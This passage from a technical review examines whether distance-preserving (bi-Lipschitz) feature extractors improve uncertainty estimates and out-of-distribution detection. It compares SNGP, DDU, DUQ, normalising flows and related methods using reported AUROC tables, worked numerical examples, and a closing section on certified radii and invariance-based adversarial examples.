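A good model therefore has to estimate π, and Liu and colleagues propose to do so from the input's distance to the training data. Since π is a probability, distance is a good substitute only if it tracks familiarity. They require a "suitable" metric, such as similarity of meaning for sentences, but spectral normalisation acts on the numbers that enter the network, whether or not distances between them reflect meaning. They also note that assuming the worst case can be too pessimistic. If a classifier trained on other trucks is given its first pickup truck, assigning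 equal probability to every class discards the sensible guess that it is a truck.

The Gaussian process measures the similarity of two inputs with feature vectors h and h′ by exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). Its variance is low near training examples and rises with distance from them. With one training example whose value is known exactly, the variance at feature distance d is 1 − exp(−d²). This is 0 at the example, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2.

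With N training examples, an exact Gaussian process must invert an N-by-N matrix, which takes time proportional to N³. SNGP avoids this in four steps:

1. It turns each feature vector h into D = 1,024 random cosines, Φ = √(2/D) cos(b − Wh). The program draws W and b once and never trains them. The inner product of two such vectors approximates the similarity above.
2. Ordinary training fits a linear output layer on Φ, together with the rest of the network.
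3. In the last pass over the training data, the program adds up a matrix. For two classes, it is τI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i and τ is a small constant. Its inverse, S, describes the remaining uncertainty in the output weights.
4. For a new input, the variance is v = ΦᵀSΦ, and the network divides its raw score by √(1 + πv/8), where π is now the usual constant 3.14.

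A raw score of 4 gives a probability of 98% if the variance is 0, but only 79% if the variance is 20. Far from the training data, an exact Gaussian process also moves the raw score towards zero. The approximation adds some ripples to this behaviour because its cosines repeat.

The variance depends only on the features, so feature collapse would still hide unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore apply spectral normalisation to the residual blocks, so that the features keep some of the distance between inputs. Their separate tests of each component show how much each one contributed. The table gives the AUROC averaged over ten training runs.

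| Training data and unfamiliar data | Neither component | Spectral normalisation only | Gaussian process only | Both (SNGP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| CLINC (requests to a chatbot) | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
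| Bacterial DNA, newer species | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

On images, almost all the improvement came from the Gaussian process. Adding spectral normalisation to an ordinary network changed the AUROC by at most 0.002. Adding it to a network with the Gaussian process changed the result by between −0.004 and 0.011, and even the largest gain is smaller than the spread of about 0.02 between training runs. Spectral normalisation seemed to help on chatbot requests and DNA, where it added 0.028 and 0.018 on top of the Gaussian process.

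### The theorem and the settings

The theory behind SNGP uses the residual-block inequality from the previous section, which gives a positive lower bound only if the correction in every block has a Lipschitz constant below 1. Liu and colleagues' statement also allows a constant of exactly 1, but the bound is then zero. The theorem also requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input.

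In practice, SNGP has a norm limit c. When the estimated norm of a weight matrix is above c, the program rescales the matrix to bring it down to c, and otherwise leaves it alone. These are the limits that Liu and colleagues used:

| Task | Network | Norm limit | What the theorem lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 6.0 | A limit below 1, equal dimensions |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 6.0 | A limit below 1, equal dimensions |
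| CLINC | BERT, a language model | 0.95, on one layer | A residual connection around that layer |
| Bacterial DNA | One convolution and one dense layer | 10.0 | A limit below 1, residual blocks |

Limiting the norm of each convolution to 6 does not rule out collapse. If a block computes x + g(x), the correction g(x) = −x has a Lipschitz constant of only 1 but makes the output zero for every input. In a Wide ResNet, each correction contains two convolutions, so the product of their norms can reach 36.

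The CLINC limit is below 1, but Liu and colleagues applied it only to the dense layer after the transformer. They did not constrain the transformer layers because they thought BERT's pre-training already preserved distances well enough. The dense layer has no residual connection, so a limit of 0.95 sets a maximum on how much it can stretch its input but no minimum. The DNA network has no residual connections either. The theorem therefore cannot explain the gains on the two tasks where spectral normalisation helped most.

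The upper bound is hardly more useful at these settings. Wide ResNet-28-10 has 12 blocks. If each stretches distances by up to a factor of 1 + 36, the bound for the whole network is more than 10¹⁸, before counting batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's signals.

Liu and colleagues chose such loose limits because smaller ones reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks, probably because their method does not control a convolution's true norm precisely, and because batch normalisation and dropout can change it again. They recommend trying limits of 0.9, 0.95, 1, 2 and so on, and keeping the smallest that does not reduce accuracy. This procedure gives up the lower bound whenever it conflicts with accuracy.

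They also acknowledge that a network that reduces dimensions cannot preserve distances exactly, and that doing so would probably be undesirable, so they aim to preserve them approximately. Wide ResNet-28-10 turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features, so no positive lower bound can hold over all images.

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent software, a Python library that converts existing models into ones that report uncertainty. The paper's ImageNet benchmark for OOD detection starts from a ResNet-50, which normally reduces 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 features. Because of this reduction, SNGP's theorem again cannot cover the whole network, whatever norm limit a user sets.

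SNGP's features need not collapse, because a network can preserve useful distances without meeting the theorem's sufficient condition. Liu and colleagues' tests on two-dimensional points come closest to the theorem's conditions. Their network expands the 2 inputs to 128 dimensions, then applies 12 residual layers of that width. Without spectral normalisation, the uncertainty depended strongly on the distance to the decision boundary, so the network could be confident far from any data. With it, the uncertainty rose with distance from the data, much as in an exact Gaussian process. For images, spectral normalisation made little difference, as the table above shows.

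### A density fitted after training

If good features are what matters, a detector may not need a special output layer. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this in 2021 with DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty). They trained an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, and made small changes to the architecture to increase sensitivity. After training, they computed the mean μ_y and covariance matrix Σ_y of the features in each class y. The density of a new feature vector z is then

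q(z) = Σ_y q(y) N(z; μ_y, Σ_y),

where N is the Gaussian density and q(y) is the share of training examples in class y. A low density marks the input as unfamiliar. Fitting takes one pass over the training data and needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

DDU keeps the softmax layer to measure ambiguity. DUQ has trouble distinguishing ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. It may place a digit that resembles both a 1 and a 7 between the two classes' centroids, where the score falls so fast that the digit looks far from both. DDU can give such a digit a high density, because similar digits occurred in training, and still make an uncertain softmax prediction.

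Mukhoti and colleagues tested this separation with active learning, in which a program selects the images that a person should label next. Their pool had 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one, so selecting the images with the most uncertain predictions wastes most of the labels on ambiguous digits. With 240 labels, DDU reached 70% accuracy, while the version that relied on the softmax prediction never got above about 50%.

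For OOD detection, they trained Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and averaged the AUROC over 25 runs.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU matched the ensemble with a fraction of the compute, and DUQ did worse than an ordinary network on all three tests. SNGP's score on SVHN was below the 0.960 that its inventors reported, which suggests that implementation details matter as much as some of the differences between methods.

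The results were much weaker on ImageNet-O, a set of images selected because they fool ImageNet classifiers. DDU reached 0.594 with a ResNet-50 and 0.632 with a wider network. An ordinary softmax score performed close to chance with both networks.

Mukhoti and colleagues credit the bi-Lipschitz constraint. As evidence, they cite VGG-16, where fitting Gaussians to the network's features gave 0.517 on ImageNet-O, below the 0.566 of an ensemble of three VGG-16 networks. But their VGG-16 had neither residual connections nor spectral normalisation, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two mattered. They also say that residual connections may help without any normalisation.

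Liu and colleagues' results better separate the effect of the density score from that of spectral normalisation. They scored ordinary softmax networks with a detector that, like DDU's, fits one Gaussian per class, but gives all classes the same covariance matrix. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.960 with spectral normalisation and 0.959 without it. Against CIFAR-100, it was 0.892 and 0.891. These results suggest that much of DDU's success could come from the density score, but they don't settle what happens under a tighter constraint, because the normalised networks used a limit of 6 and didn't include DDU's changes to the architecture.

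The same detector did badly on SNGP's own features, with an AUROC of 0.742 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 0.533, close to guessing, for CIFAR-100 against SVHN. Liu and colleagues suspect that networks with the Gaussian process layer preserve more of the image background, which makes the distance sensitive to irrelevant differences. On the first pair, they raised the AUROC to 0.899 by subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features.

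### How a Gaussian density changes the need for both bounds

A Gaussian density depends less on low distortion than plain distance does, because it scales each difference by the spread of the training features in the same direction. The earlier map from (x, y) to (x, 0.01y) placed an unfamiliar input only 0.2 away from a familiar one, although they were 20 apart in y. If the familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 in y, their features have a standard deviation of 0.001. The unfamiliar input is then 200 standard deviations away, the same as before the map shrank y.

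More generally, applying an invertible linear map to all the features doesn't change how this detector ranks inputs if it refits the Gaussians afterwards. A detector like DDU can therefore correct for a large but uniform shrinkage in one direction. It can't recover a direction that the network has removed entirely, or undo a fold that gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones.

This correction weakens the protection from the upper bound. A detector's score has the same Lipschitz bound L as the features if it is the plain distance to a class average. If the detector measures distance in standard deviations, the bound becomes L divided by the smallest standard deviation of the features. With L = 1 and a smallest standard deviation of 0.001, a change of 0.01 in the input could move the score by 10 standard deviations, so a 1-Lipschitz feature extractor does not guarantee a robust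 density score.

### A score trained to measure distance

Constraining the score itself can avoid this problem. In the one-class method that Béthune, Novello and colleagues published in 2023, a 1-Lipschitz network learns the signed distance to the region that the training data occupy. The score f(x) is positive inside the region and negative outside.

Training needs negative examples, but the method has only familiar data. Purely random images would be poor negatives, because they look like noise and lie so far from real images that many very different boundaries would separate the two. The method therefore generates its own negatives in a loop:

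1. It draws random points from the whole space of possible inputs.
2. It moves each point z towards the current boundary by the step −η f(z)∇f(z)/‖∇f(z)‖², where η is a random number between 0 and 1, and may repeat this several times.
3. It trains f to give positive scores to the real data and negative scores to the generated points, using the HKR loss described earlier, and then starts again.

Suppose the data lie between −1 and 1 on a line and the current score is f(z) = 2 − |z|, whose boundary is too wide. At the point 5, the score is −3 and the gradient is −1, so the step moves the point to 5 − 3η. With η = 1 it lands on the boundary at 2, and with a smaller η it stops between 2 and 5. With further training, the model learns to reject the points near 2, and the boundary moves inwards.

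This detector needs a slope close to 1 as inputs move away from the data, so the gradient-preserving layers described earlier are useful. It doesn't need a positive lower Lipschitz bound, because it only has to measure how far each input is from the data. Two unfamiliar inputs on opposite sides of the data can get the same score without harm.

The upper bound also makes a low score informative. If an input scores −3 and every training example scores at least 0, the input must be at least 3 away from all of them, because a 1-Lipschitz score differs between two inputs by at most the distance between them. This holds even if training was imperfect. A high score has no such guarantee, since an imperfectly trained network may be too flat and accept inputs far from the data.

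Béthune, Novello and colleagues also introduced a certified AUROC. If the scores come from a 1-Lipschitz network, an attacker who changes each input by up to ε can move each score by at most ε, so the gap between a familiar and an unfamiliar input can shrink by at most 2ε. The certified AUROC is the fraction of pairs whose gap is larger than 2ε, and no attack of that size can push the AUROC below it. In the earlier example, familiar inputs scored 1, 2 and 4 on a scale of unfamiliarity and unfamiliar ones scored 3 and 5, which gave an ordinary AUROC of 5/6. If ε is 0.6, three of the six pairs have a gap above 1.2, so the certified AUROC is 0.5.

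They reported that the method was competitive with other one-class detectors on tables of numbers and on images, and that it resisted attacks far better. Its weakness on images is that it measures distance between pixel values. A detector that learned the signed distance exactly could therefore treat the striped image described earlier as highly unfamiliar once it is shifted by one pixel.

A looser approach limits the score's slope only near the training examples. *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues, European Conference on Computer Vision, 2024) trains on an additional collection of unfamiliar images and uses a gradient penalty to make the network score each image and its close neighbours similarly. The paper reports a 4% improvement on ImageNet over the best earlier method, measured by how many unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when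 it also accepts 95% of familiar ones. Such a gradient penalty gives no certificate for new inputs, for the reasons given earlier. It also sets no minimum sensitivity, so the method depends on the additional images to teach the network which inputs to reject.

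## Does preserving distance improve detection?

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) independently compared DUQ, SNGP and DDU. If these methods work because their features preserve distance, stronger regularisation should improve their uncertainty estimates, at least up to a point.

To check this, they trained small networks on MNIST at many regularisation strengths, then rotated the test digits in steps of 20 degrees, up to 180. They measured how well each network's uncertainty separated its correct predictions from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For DUQ, the correlation between the weight of the gradient penalty and this score was −0.83, so a stronger penalty went with worse uncertainty estimates. The correlation was 0.58 for SNGP and −0.30 for DDU. For these two methods, a smaller norm limit means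 stronger regularisation, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the correlations account for this. It is therefore uncertain whether stronger regularisation went with better or worse scores. Regularisation strength had little effect on how well the three methods detected images from other datasets.

This result is evidence against the simple claim that preserving distance improves detection, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The networks had three ordinary ReLU layers of 100 units each. They reduced 784 pixel values to 100 features and had no residual connections, so spectral normalisation could not give them a positive lower bound. The norm limits for DDU and SNGP ranged from 1 to 15, but the residual-block guarantee needs a value below 1. The experiment therefore varied a loose upper bound. The rotations are also an awkward test for any feature-based method, because a 6 turned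 by 180 degrees looks like an ordinary 9.

Postels and colleagues chose each method's regularisation strength by its loss on held-out familiar images. For DUQ, the best penalty weight was 0, so their later comparisons tested DUQ without the gradient penalty that was supposed to prevent collapse.

One method, MIR, did improve steadily with stronger regularisation. It adds a decoder that reconstructs the input from the features, so the features must retain information about the input, but their distances need not match pixel distances in any fixed way. Its correlation was 0.76, and its rank correlation, which only considers order, was 0.96. Retaining more information about the input seems to have helped, although the evidence comes from small networks and simple images.

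### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Postels and colleagues also tested larger networks on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. They again asked whether uncertainty separated correct from wrong predictions, which they treat as a relaxed form of calibration. The first column of the table gives the AUROC for this task, and the other two give it for detecting images from other datasets.

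| Method | Correct vs wrong, corrupted CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax network | 0.782 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.885 | 0.820 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.937 | 0.758 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.843 | 0.766 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.663 | 0.638 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.992 | 0.921 |

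Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with different units switched off at random and measures how much the predictions disagree. DCU trains its features to tell individual images apart while ignoring changes such as cropping, and then fits Gaussians to them as DDU does. It had the best detection results in these two columns, although it doesn't constrain pixel distances. But it was also trained for longer, with more data augmentation, and had higher accuracy, so its results can't be attributed to one cause.

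SNGP was the only one of the three distance-based methods to beat the softmax network in the first column. The columns differ because unfamiliarity and error are different things. A network may correctly label a truck in fog that looks unlike any training image, and it may mislabel an ordinary picture of a cat that resembles a dog. A density fitted to the features can flag the truck but provides no basis for flagging the cat. DDU uses its softmax layer to flag images like the cat, so judging the density alone tests only half of the method.

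DDU's detection results are harder to explain. Postels and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.663 against SVHN, far below the 0.979 that Mukhoti and colleagues reported. They used a different network and wrote their own version of DDU, but used published code for DUQ and SNGP. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still rate DUQ and DDU as top-tier for OOD detection. Because DDU's results vary this much between implementations, they are weak evidence for or against the principle behind it.

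The calibration problem persisted in a more realistic test, where networks labelled every pixel of simulated street scenes as the sun set and the rain grew heavier. DDU's AUROC for separating correct from wrong pixels was 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently outperformed the softmax network, but on these scenes they report 0.853 for SNGP and 0.854 for softmax. An ensemble scored 0.863.

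They suspect that regularisation strength mattered so little because Euclidean distance means little for images. That would explain the results, but they didn't measure how well any network preserved distance.

### A control for ordinary regularisation

Spectral normalisation restricts a network's weights, and almost any such restriction can reduce overfitting, so a fair test has to compare it with another regulariser and measure distance preservation under both. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) ran such a test for regression on tables of numbers in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*.

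The experiment required tasks where the right amount of uncertainty is known. The inputs came from 13 real datasets, but the outputs were generated by functions drawn at random with a known procedure. Knowing the procedure made it possible to work out, given some training data, which functions were still plausible and how wrong a network's prediction was likely to be.

Suppose two functions remain equally plausible, and at some input one gives 2 and the other gives 4. A network that predicts 5 has an expected squared error of (9 + 1)/2 = 5, not counting noise in the data. This is the variance of the two plausible values (1) plus the squared distance between the prediction and their mean (4). Wizgall and colleagues call this total the posterior excess risk and measured how well each method's epistemic uncertainty ranked inputs by it. They ran each of 312 tasks ten times. The tasks differed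 in their functions, noise patterns and amounts of missing data.

A version of SNGP reached a rank correlation of 0.65. Deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on learned features but doesn't constrain the feature extractor, reached 0.38. The two methods also differ in how they build the Gaussian process, so this gap alone doesn't show what spectral normalisation contributed.

The more informative experiment added spectral normalisation to eight neural network methods and, as a control, retrained them with strong weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero. On average, spectral normalisation raised the measure of local distance preservation by 0.21, compared with 0.01 for weight decay.

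Spectral normalisation raised the correlation between uncertainty and posterior excess risk by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that compute uncertainty from one network's features. Weight decay achieved at most half of that gain, so ordinary regularisation accounts for only some of it. For two of these methods, which estimate the uncertainty in the last layer's weights much as SNGP does, Wizgall and colleagues found that improved distance preservation accounted for the gain. The gain also grew with depth, as expected, since deeper unconstrained networks preserved distance worst. Spectral normalisation made no difference for ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which rely on disagreement between predictions.

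This is the clearest evidence that preserving distance helps, and it doesn't depend on a guaranteed lower bound. The networks applied a ReLU after each residual addition, which removes the guarantee at any norm limit. For example, if the correction is −1 for every input, its Lipschitz constant is 0, but the ReLU maps both 0.2 and 0.8 to 0. The norm limits could also be as high as 3. Spectral normalisation made the networks preserve distance better in practice, but it didn't rule out collapse.

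This evidence is narrow, though. The networks had at most four residual blocks, and distances between standardised measurements are probably more meaningful than distances between pixel values. Estimating the risk of a prediction is also a different task from OOD detection.

### When unfamiliar inputs are not far away

Wizgall and colleagues tested detection separately by training on chemical measurements of white wines and using each method's epistemic uncertainty to pick out red ones. They then repeated the test with red and white wines selected to be equally far from the training data. The table shows the AUROC for some of the methods.

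| Score | All wines | Wines matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep kernel learning | 0.867 | 0.469 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Mahalanobis distance between the raw measurements | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

Mahalanobis distance measures distance in standard deviations, as DDU's Gaussians do. Without using any learned features, it beat every neural network method in the first test. In the second, both it and SNGP were nearly useless. The classifier still told the matched wines apart easily, scoring 0.954, but the wines differed in combinations of measurements rather than in distance from the training data.

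If a feature extractor has a distortion of 1, a nearest-neighbour detector ranks inputs the same way whether it uses their features or their raw values, so it can do no better than the original distance. On wines, that distance was excellent for detecting one kind of unfamiliar input and close to guessing for another. To beat the original distance, an extractor has to change some distances relative to others.

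### A penalty on both bounds

Spectral normalisation only pushes down a layer's largest singular value. Venkataramanan and Denzler (2025), in *Distance-informed Neural Processes*, penalise small singular values as well. A neural process is a network that takes a set of example points from an unknown function and predicts its value at new inputs. Their version, DNP, compares a new input with the examples by the distance between their features. To stop the feature extractor from distorting these distances, they add to the training loss, for each layer,

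max(0, λ₁ − σ_min)² + max(0, σ_max − λ₂)²,

where σ_min and σ_max are the layer's smallest and largest singular values and λ₁ and λ₂ are the chosen limits. Combined with an activation such as leaky ReLU, which never flattens completely, this can keep a network bi-Lipschitz without residual connections.

The penalty misses directions that a layer discards when it reduces the number of dimensions. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 2, the map from (x, y) to (x, 0.01y) has a penalty of 0.49², or about 0.24, because its singular values are 1 and 0.01. The map from (x, y) to x discards y, but its penalty is zero because its one-row weight matrix has only one singular value, which is 1. Venkataramanan and Denzler compute singular values from the smaller of WWᵀ and WᵀW, which leaves out the discarded directions. This omission matters in practice because DNP maps inputs to low-dimensional features.

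DNP also loses some of the distance information that the feature extractor preserved. It gives each example a weight that falls exponentially with its feature distance from the input, then divides the weights by their total. With two examples at distances 1 and 2 (in units of the method's length scale), the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. At distances 101 and 102, they are the same. Because the weights always add up to 1, they cannot all approach zero for an input far from every example, although the paper states that they do. Information about how far away the input is must reach the output another way, such as through the decoder, which also receives the input's own features.

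Venkataramanan and Denzler report that their model, DNP, gives better-calibrated uncertainty and better separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Comparing it with earlier neural processes doesn't show that the bi-Lipschitz penalty alone caused these improvements, because DNP also adds new latent variables for individual inputs. Their most direct illustration of the penalty is a two-dimensional example in which an ordinary three-layer network distorts the arrangement of the points, while the penalised network largely preserves it.

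### Does a small Lipschitz constant cause collapse?

Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, argue that Lipschitz constraints can make feature collapse worse. They start from a standard theorem on the concentration of measure. If x is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, and f is a function with one output and Lipschitz constant τ, then for every s > 0

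P(|f(x) − E f(x)| > s) ≤ 2 exp(−s² / (2τ²σ²)).

A smaller τ makes the right-hand side smaller, so the outputs gather more tightly around their mean. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a smaller Lipschitz constant increases feature collapse.

The theorem is correct, but the conclusion drawn from it fails when f is rescaled. With τ = 1 and σ = 1, the probability that f differs from its mean by more than 3 is at most 2 exp(−4.5), or about 2%. Dividing f by 10 reduces τ to 0.1, and the probability that it differs from its mean by more than 0.3 has the same bound. The outputs are ten times closer together, but the distances they might be compared with shrink by the same factor. As explained earlier, such rescaling changes neither the distortion nor the AUROC of a detector based on feature distance.

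The theorem also covers only one output at a time, and small differences in many outputs can add up to a large distance. For example, the identity map on 3,072 inputs has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and each of its outputs concentrates around its mean as the theorem requires. But two random Gaussian inputs with σ = 1 are about √(2 × 3072), or 78, apart, and the identity map preserves that distance exactly.

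A version of the argument holds when the detector has a fixed length scale. In SNGP, two feature vectors at distance 2 have a similarity of 0.14, but if the network shrinks all features tenfold, the similarity rises to 0.98 and the two inputs look almost identical. Shrinking the kernel's length scale by the same factor returns the similarity to 0.14, so a small Lipschitz constant is a problem only when the length scale doesn't match the scale of the features.

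The lower bound m can never exceed the upper bound L, so a low L limits how high m can be. But if m stays the same, reducing L brings the distortion closer to 1, which moves the network away from collapse.

Their own method, DDAR, drops the constraint and describes each input by the cosines of the angles between its feature vector and a set of learned reference vectors. They call the result distance-preserving, but the inequality they give is only an upper bound. The cosines don't depend on the feature vector's length, so (1, 0) and (2, 0) get identical descriptions. They report that DDAR outperforms earlier methods that use a single run of one network. If so, the reason can't be a guaranteed minimum sensitivity in this layer, because the layer doesn't have one.

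### Compact features and better scores

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) studies collapse more directly, by encouraging it. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls the features of each training image towards the centre of its class. CenterLoss improved classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC for OOD detection from 0.948 to 0.937.

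CenterLoss is also a regulariser, so this result counts against the idea that any extra regularisation improves detection. It fits the view that a network should keep differences it doesn't need for classification. However, the drop is only 0.012, and Liu and colleagues saw a larger spread between training runs in one of their image tests.

The absolute scores also aren't directly comparable. The final part of Ray's detector was trained on 5,000 house numbers from SVHN, and the three test sets include other SVHN images. An ordinary ensemble, which scored 0.883, had no such training. This doesn't bias the comparison of Ray's detector with and without CenterLoss, provided that both versions were trained on SVHN in the same way.

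Detection depends on which differences the network keeps. Ray's best detector divides every feature vector by its length before measuring distances. Like DDAR, it discards one direction of variation entirely and so has no positive lower bound, yet it scored higher than the other methods in the comparison.

In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from experiments with fixed feature extractors. They trained networks on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and used the other five, along with SVHN, as unfamiliar images. One of their detectors consists of 32 linear functions of the features, trained to give values near zero on familiar images, so large values mark an image as unfamiliar.

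With features from a small convolutional network, this detector's AUROC against SVHN was 0.223, meaning it scored the house number as more familiar than the in-distribution image in about 78% of pairs. With features from a wide residual network, the AUROC rose to 0.792. The change of network also raised the AUROC of an ensemble of 32 ordinary last layers, which share the same features, from 0.697 to 0.845.

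Gillis, Spadon and colleagues, who also varied the network's depth and spectral normalisation, conclude that how well such ensembles detect depends on the quality of the features and not on bi-Lipschitz conditioning. Comparing the two networks can't establish this on its own, because the wide network was more accurate (93.5% against 82.1%) but also had residual connections, which may preserve distance better.

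They also improved detection without changing the features. Replacing the length of the detector's 32-number output with a score based on its direction raised the AUROC for the five unseen classes by 0.16 to 0.18 on every network, and it removed the reversed ranking of SVHN. If a new score can separate inputs that the old one confused, their features had not fully collapsed. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues attribute the SVHN failure to the features in one part of the paper and to the score in another. Both explanations can be partly right, since changing either the features or the score fixed the failure.

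### Invertible networks that rate unfamiliar images as likely

Normalising flows are the sharpest counterexample to the idea that avoiding collapse is enough. A flow is an invertible network f that turns images into vectors of the same dimension, and training makes these vectors look like samples from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. Because f is invertible, it never gives two images the same output. It also provides an explicit probability density for every image,

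log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where p_Z is the Gaussian density and J is the Jacobian of f. The last term corrects for how much the network stretches or shrinks volume around x.

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that flows trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images, so a detector that flags low-density images can miss unfamiliar ones. Postels and colleagues cite this work when they warn that invertible networks remain vulnerable to unfamiliar data, even though they lose no information before the final classification stage.

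A flow can assign a higher density to an unfamiliar image than to familiar ones even when its distortion is 1, so this failure does not require the hidden near-collapse that is possible in an invertible network with very high distortion. Suppose familiar images consist of pure noise, with 3,072 independent pixel values drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ideal flow is then the identity map, which preserves every distance, and its density is exactly right. A typical noise image has a length of about √3072, or 55, so its log density is about 3072/2 = 1,536 lower than that of a uniform grey image whose pixel values are all 0. The flow therefore assigns the grey image a density about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher, although the noise distribution would practically never produce it.

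A detector based on distance to the training examples fails here too. Two noise images are about 78 apart, but the grey image is only about 55 from each of them, so the detector rates it as more familiar than a new noise image. The earlier guarantee for nearest-neighbour detectors still holds, because it applies only when unfamiliar inputs lie farther from the training examples than familiar ones do. The grey image lies closer because it is in the middle of the noise images, where there are no training examples.

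Nalisnick and colleagues gave a similar explanation for SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. These images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so in this sense they lie inside the CIFAR-10 distribution. In the noise example, a detector that also flagged unusually high densities would catch the grey image without any change to the features.

In 2020, Kirichenko and colleagues added another explanation when they found that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate and learn little about what the images show. These pixel relationships are similar in many kinds of photograph. Detection improved when they changed the flow's layers to make it rely less on neighbouring pixels.

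Postels and colleagues expect that methods such as MIR could have the same problem if their regularisation is strong. As the features retain more of the input, a density fitted to them becomes more like one fitted to the images themselves, and shares its tendency to assign high likelihood to simple but unfamiliar images.

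## When too little sensitivity makes a classifier wrong

Low sensitivity can also cause errors on ordinary inputs that a detector has no reason to flag. Suppose someone adds a few strokes to a handwritten 1 so that everyone reads it as a 7, but the classifier still answers 1. A certificate doesn't protect against this error. If the altered digit lies within the certified radius of the original, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will still answer 1.

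In an ordinary adversarial example, the prediction changes although the true class stays the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, attribute such errors to excessive sensitivity and errors like the altered 7 to excessive invariance. They use the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an input whose true class changes while the network's response stays the same. To apply this definition, someone has to decide the true class, usually a group of people who label the images.

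If changes can be of any size, the same mistake can count as either an invariance error or a sensitivity error. When a 1 is altered into a 7 and the classifier still labels it 1, the mistake is an invariance error relative to the original 1, but a sensitivity error relative to another 7 that the classifier gets right. A limit on the size of the change separates the two, because the original 1 may be close to the altered image and the other 7 far from it.

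### Why two certified radii compete

Suppose a classifier correctly labels two inputs, x and x′, that belong to different classes and lie a distance d apart. If their certified radii r and r′ added up to more than d, some point on the straight line between them would lie within both radii. The classifier would have to give that point two different labels, which is impossible. So

r + r′ ≤ d.

This limit holds for every valid certificate and every norm. For Lipschitz certificates, it also follows from the scores. The score for the class of x minus the score for the class of x′ is at least the gap M at x and at most −M′ at x′, so this difference must fall by at least M + M′ over the distance d. A Lipschitz bound L allows a fall of at most √2 · Ld, and dividing by √2 · L gives the same limit. The two radii can add up to d only if the difference falls at the maximum rate the bound allows all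 along the line between the inputs.

The earlier 1 becomes a 7 when six pixels turn white. In a greyscale image, the two digits are √6, or about 2.45, apart. If the classifier labels both correctly and the 1 has a certified radius of 1.58, the radius used in the GloRo audit, then the 7 can have a certified radius of at most 0.87. A certified radius of 2.5 around the 1 would include the 7, which would guarantee that the classifier labels the 7 as a 1.

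The largest safe radius may be even smaller. If people already read the digit as a 7 after four of the six pixels turn white, any radius above 2 around the 1 is too large.

Certified accuracy doesn't penalise such radii. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy only if every image within the chosen radius keeps its original class.

### Different images with the same scores

To study excessive invariance, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network whose output has as many numbers as its input. The classifier uses some of the output numbers as class scores and ignores the rest. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, so its accuracy was fairly typical for the time.

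They then combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. On both MNIST and ImageNet, the resulting image looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first. The object in an ImageNet picture could change completely without changing any of the 1,000 class probabilities.

An ordinary network has no exact inverse, so the attack on ResNet-152 adjusted one image until the network's scores for it nearly matched its scores for another. ResNet-152 failed in the same way.

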